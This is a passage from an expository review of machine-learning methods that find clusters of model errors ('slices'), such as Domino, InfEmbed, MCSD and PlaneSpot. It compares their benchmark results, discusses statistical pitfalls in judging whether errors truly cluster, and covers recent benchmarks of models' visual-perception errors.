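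Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, use neighbours instead. They link each case to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's space, which produces a network of links that follows the shape of the data. A slice is compact if its members have many links to each other. Their method, MCSD, gives each case a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,l_i + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i\,w_j\,q_{ij}$$

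where l is the model's loss on a case and q is 1 if two cases are linked and 0 otherwise. The weights can't add up to more than a chosen share of the dataset. The cases with the highest weights form the slice.

Both papers compared their methods with Domino on planted slices from Eyuboglu and colleagues' collection. The table covers only photographs. It shows the share of the ten photographs most strongly assigned to a discovered slice that belonged to the planted slice.

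| Method | Rare subclass | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino, 2023 comparison | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| InfEmbed | 65% | 55% | 67% |
| Domino, 2025 comparison | 53% | 36% | 52% |
| MCSD | 61% | 47% | 61% |

Both newer methods beat Domino, but Domino's scores differ by 8 to 13 points between the two comparisons. MCSD's advantage over Domino is about as large, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

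A model may also have weaknesses besides the planted slice, so if a method returns a different group, that group might be a mistake or a real weakness that nobody planted. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoided this problem with artificial pictures of simple shapes. They trained networks to detect squares, mislabeling pictures with chosen combinations of features to create blind spots. The networks were right about 99% of the time outside these blind spots and almost never inside them, so Plumb and colleagues knew every blind spot.

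They then repeated the test with photographs and counted looser matches as successes. The table shows the average share of planted blind spots that each method found. PlaneSpot, their own method, reduces the network's learned features to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence in the true class, and clusters the result.

| Method | Artificial pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
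| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Every method did much worse on photographs. The methods also missed more blind spots when a network had several, often because they merged two blind spots into one group. Most methods were worse at finding narrowly defined blind spots.

The ranking of the methods also varies between tests. Domino did worse than Spotlight on artificial pictures but better on photographs, partly because CLIP's features suit photographs. PlaneSpot came first in both tests but last of four methods in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

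### Slices in ordinary models

Planted slices test whether a method can find a cluster that exists, but testing whether errors cluster on their own requires models that nobody has tampered with.

Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to a standard network on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They searched for groups of at least 25 images on which accuracy was 40% or less, and found 25 such groups, with 954 images in total. The network's accuracy was 35% on these images and 69% overall. In one group, it mostly mistook sidewinders for horned vipers. Another group contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that most worsened the network's predictions on that group all showed clock hands, which the network apparently represented as similar to thin snakes.

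In another test, a language model sorted 7,600 news articles into four topics and made 475 errors. InfEmbed produced nine groups, totaling 452 articles, on which the model's accuracy was 3%. Those groups therefore contained about 92% of all its errors.

But four topics allow only 12 kinds of mistake, such as labelling business news as world news. Sorting the articles by true and predicted topic would give at most 12 groups that contained every error and nothing else, even if the errors had no other pattern. InfEmbed's groups look a lot like these. In one, every article was about business and the model labelled them all as world news. The 92% is therefore very weak evidence that the errors cluster in feature space.

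The model labelled most of the 139 articles in another group as business, while the dataset labelled them as science and technology. The articles included reports on Intel's profits and a new Google product, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the dataset's labels are wrong. This group holds more than a quarter of the model's recorded errors.

Yu and colleagues also searched models without planted slices. The table shows some of the slices that MCSD found, each within a single true class.

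| Data and true class | Accuracy on the class | Accuracy on the slice | What the cases had in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, blond hair | 76% | 34% | Men |
| Faces, hair not blond | 98% | 76% | Women in vintage-style pictures |
| Chest X-rays, ill | 46% | 32% | Taken from the front |
| Chest X-rays, healthy | 91% | 63% | Taken from the left side |
| Online comments, toxic | 61% | 25% | Positive about minority groups |

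The blond men are a plausible weakness, because models trained on this dataset can learn to associate blond hair with women. The other descriptions are less certain. MCSD picks cases with a high loss, so a model's accuracy on a slice can be much lower than on all the images that fit the slice's description. Plumb and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a method returned only the other 10%, the model would seem to fail on all such pictures.

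Yu and colleagues put more weight on compactness than on accuracy when they compared methods on these datasets. MCSD is designed to maximise compactness, so its high scores on that measure are not surprising.

### Do the descriptions hold for new images?

Johnson and colleagues checked people's descriptions of a network's errors against further images. They trained the network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, without planting any errors. Fifteen computer science students then looked at groups of 20 images from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of the network's errors, without knowing which. For each group, the students described the kind of image they thought the network did badly on.

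The researchers collected up to 40 images matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that kind of object. They found enough images for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Descriptions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

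Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The test is some of the best evidence that an ordinary model's errors fall into describable groups, because it compares the algorithm with a baseline and measures accuracy on images chosen because they match a description, not because the model got them wrong. Descriptions based on random errors were still correct about a third of the time, so large weaknesses were fairly easy to find in this network.

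The experiment covers only five types of object, and every error was a failure to detect an object. Johnson and colleagues did not measure how confident the network was. The training and test images came from the same collection, so distribution shift can't explain the weak groups.

Students were no more likely to describe a group correctly when it looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. A researcher who names a pattern after looking at a few images, as in many papers on slice discovery, could easily be wrong.

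### Extracting classes that the model never learned

Wang and colleagues point out that InfEmbed can't find a kind of error that is missing from the labelled data it searches. This is a serious limitation under distribution shift, when the labelled data may all come from the source distribution. *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples* (Abrahao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses unlabelled data from the target distribution instead.

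One method adds a sample of the target data to the training set as an extra class. It then uses cross-validation, training the model on part of the combined data, predicting the rest, and repeating this until every case has a prediction. Sampled cases that the model still assigns to the extra class count as unknown. The method drops the other sampled cases and trains a final model on the known classes plus the unknown one.

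Suppose the training set has 1,000 images of the digit 3 and none of the digit 7, and the sample contains 20 of each, all labelled "extra". Images of a 3 labelled "3" outnumber those labelled "extra" by 50 to one, so the model will usually assign the sampled 3s to their proper class. The 7s stay in the extra class because they have no other label. A very small sample may contain too few unknown cases, and a very large one can cause the model to assign known cases to the extra class.

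Abrahao and colleagues tested the method by removing whole classes from the training data. As they removed more digits from MNIST, the F1 score of an ordinary network fell from 60% to 21%, which is unavoidable when a network has no correct label for most of its inputs. With the extra class, the score stayed between 95% and 97%. When they mixed photographs of house numbers into CIFAR-10, the method detected 99.7% of the house numbers, compared with 85.1% for a method based on the network's confidence.

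Abrahao and colleagues define unknown unknowns as separable clusters in feature space, so these results don't test whether errors cluster. A missing digit or a set of house numbers satisfies the definition almost by design. The definition excludes scattered errors and errors along the boundary between two known classes. Abrahao and colleagues also assume that no labels are wrong. Their proofs require the centres of the classes to be far enough apart, and in their simulations the method worked better the farther apart the centres were.

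The method also looks for unfamiliar inputs, not errors. It would probably flag the white dogs in the earlier example, because the training set has no white dogs to outnumber them. But it would label them "unknown" even if the classifier had correctly recognised them as dogs.

### What a fair comparison with chance requires

A clustering algorithm usually returns clusters even when the errors have no pattern, and the worst of many groups will have a high error rate by chance. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong and someone divides the cases at random into 100 groups of 25. The average group has 2.5 errors, but about one group will have seven or more, an error rate of at least 28%. Domino, InfEmbed, PlaneSpot and MCSD all use the model's predictions or losses to form their groups, so they can produce groups with far higher error rates than this even when the errors are random.

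*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a clustering algorithm that can leave isolated errors unclustered. This helps, but it clusters only the errors, which can form dense groups simply because the inputs do. If a third of the photographs come from airports, many of the errors will too. *VISLIX* partly allows for this by counting the correct detections near each cluster and calculating the cluster's precision and recall.

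A fair test would compare the real data with data in which the errors have no pattern beyond what the model's confidence implies. Shuffling the true labels among cases with the same predicted class and similar confidence can produce such data. This keeps the number of errors at each confidence level roughly the same but removes their link to the other features. The whole method, including any tuning, has to run again on each shuffled dataset. If slices from the real data have a clearly higher error rate on fresh cases than slices from the shuffled data, the errors are clustered.

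Lakkaraju and colleagues' random regrouping fell short of this, because they did not run their grouping method again on the shuffled data.

The result should also hold in more than one feature space. When Eyuboglu and colleagues replaced CLIP's features with those of the trained photograph classifier, the precision of the slices fell by nearly 15 percentage points. Vine snakes and clocks were close together in InfEmbed's space but would probably be far apart in a space based on what the pictures show. Settings also affect the result. Plumb and colleagues found that two settings of one method did equally well on average but differed in which blind spots they revealed.

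Someone has to check the labels in each slice. Wrong labels can be concentrated in one kind of case, as they may in the technology news, and shuffling can't distinguish them from the model's mistakes.

### Where current models make their errors

The newest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on questions about text and images. People find these questions easy, and the five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

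According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the exam has 544 text and image questions covering 20 basic abilities. The 73% figure shows a concentration of errors only if far fewer than 73% of the questions depend on visual perception. The researchers also built the exam from questions that some model had got wrong, so it overrepresents whatever models were bad at then. Google has invited the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong, which would add to this bias.

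Chance can also make errors look more concentrated than they are. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, the best of six models from the first half of the year, answered only 9 of 85 visual questions correctly and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. People averaged 96%. Each task had only five questions, and if the nine correct answers had been spread at random, between nine and ten tasks would still have had none on average. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of which tasks were hardest for GPT-5.5. The contrast with other kinds of test is clearer, since Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% of these questions despite strong results in reasoning and coding.

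*HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a question about where a person in a picture is looking. GPT-6 Astra and three other models each answered "toward the observer" three times out of three, although the person's eyes are turned to the left. Repeating the question or comparing these models would not have revealed the error. The example was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. *HumanSightBench* also warns that a wrong answer to a visual question can come from misreading the task, faulty reasoning, the answer format or a marking mistake.

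Saying that errors concentrate in certain types of task is a weaker claim than saying that they cluster in feature space. "Visual perception" covers a huge range of inputs, and the errors could be scattered across it. Clustering means that models are likely to get inputs close to an error wrong too. Error totals for each task don't show whether this happens, and they also leave out the models' confidence.

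Neither pattern shows that a distribution shift caused the errors, since difficulty alone can produce them. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues could trace errors to a shift because they had created it. They added a visible mark, such as a tag, to every training X-ray from one age group but left the test X-rays unmarked. The worst slice consisted of test images from that age group, and about 80% of the training images that most harmed the model's performance on it carried the mark. Outside researchers can't trace errors this way in most current commercial models, because they don't have the training data.
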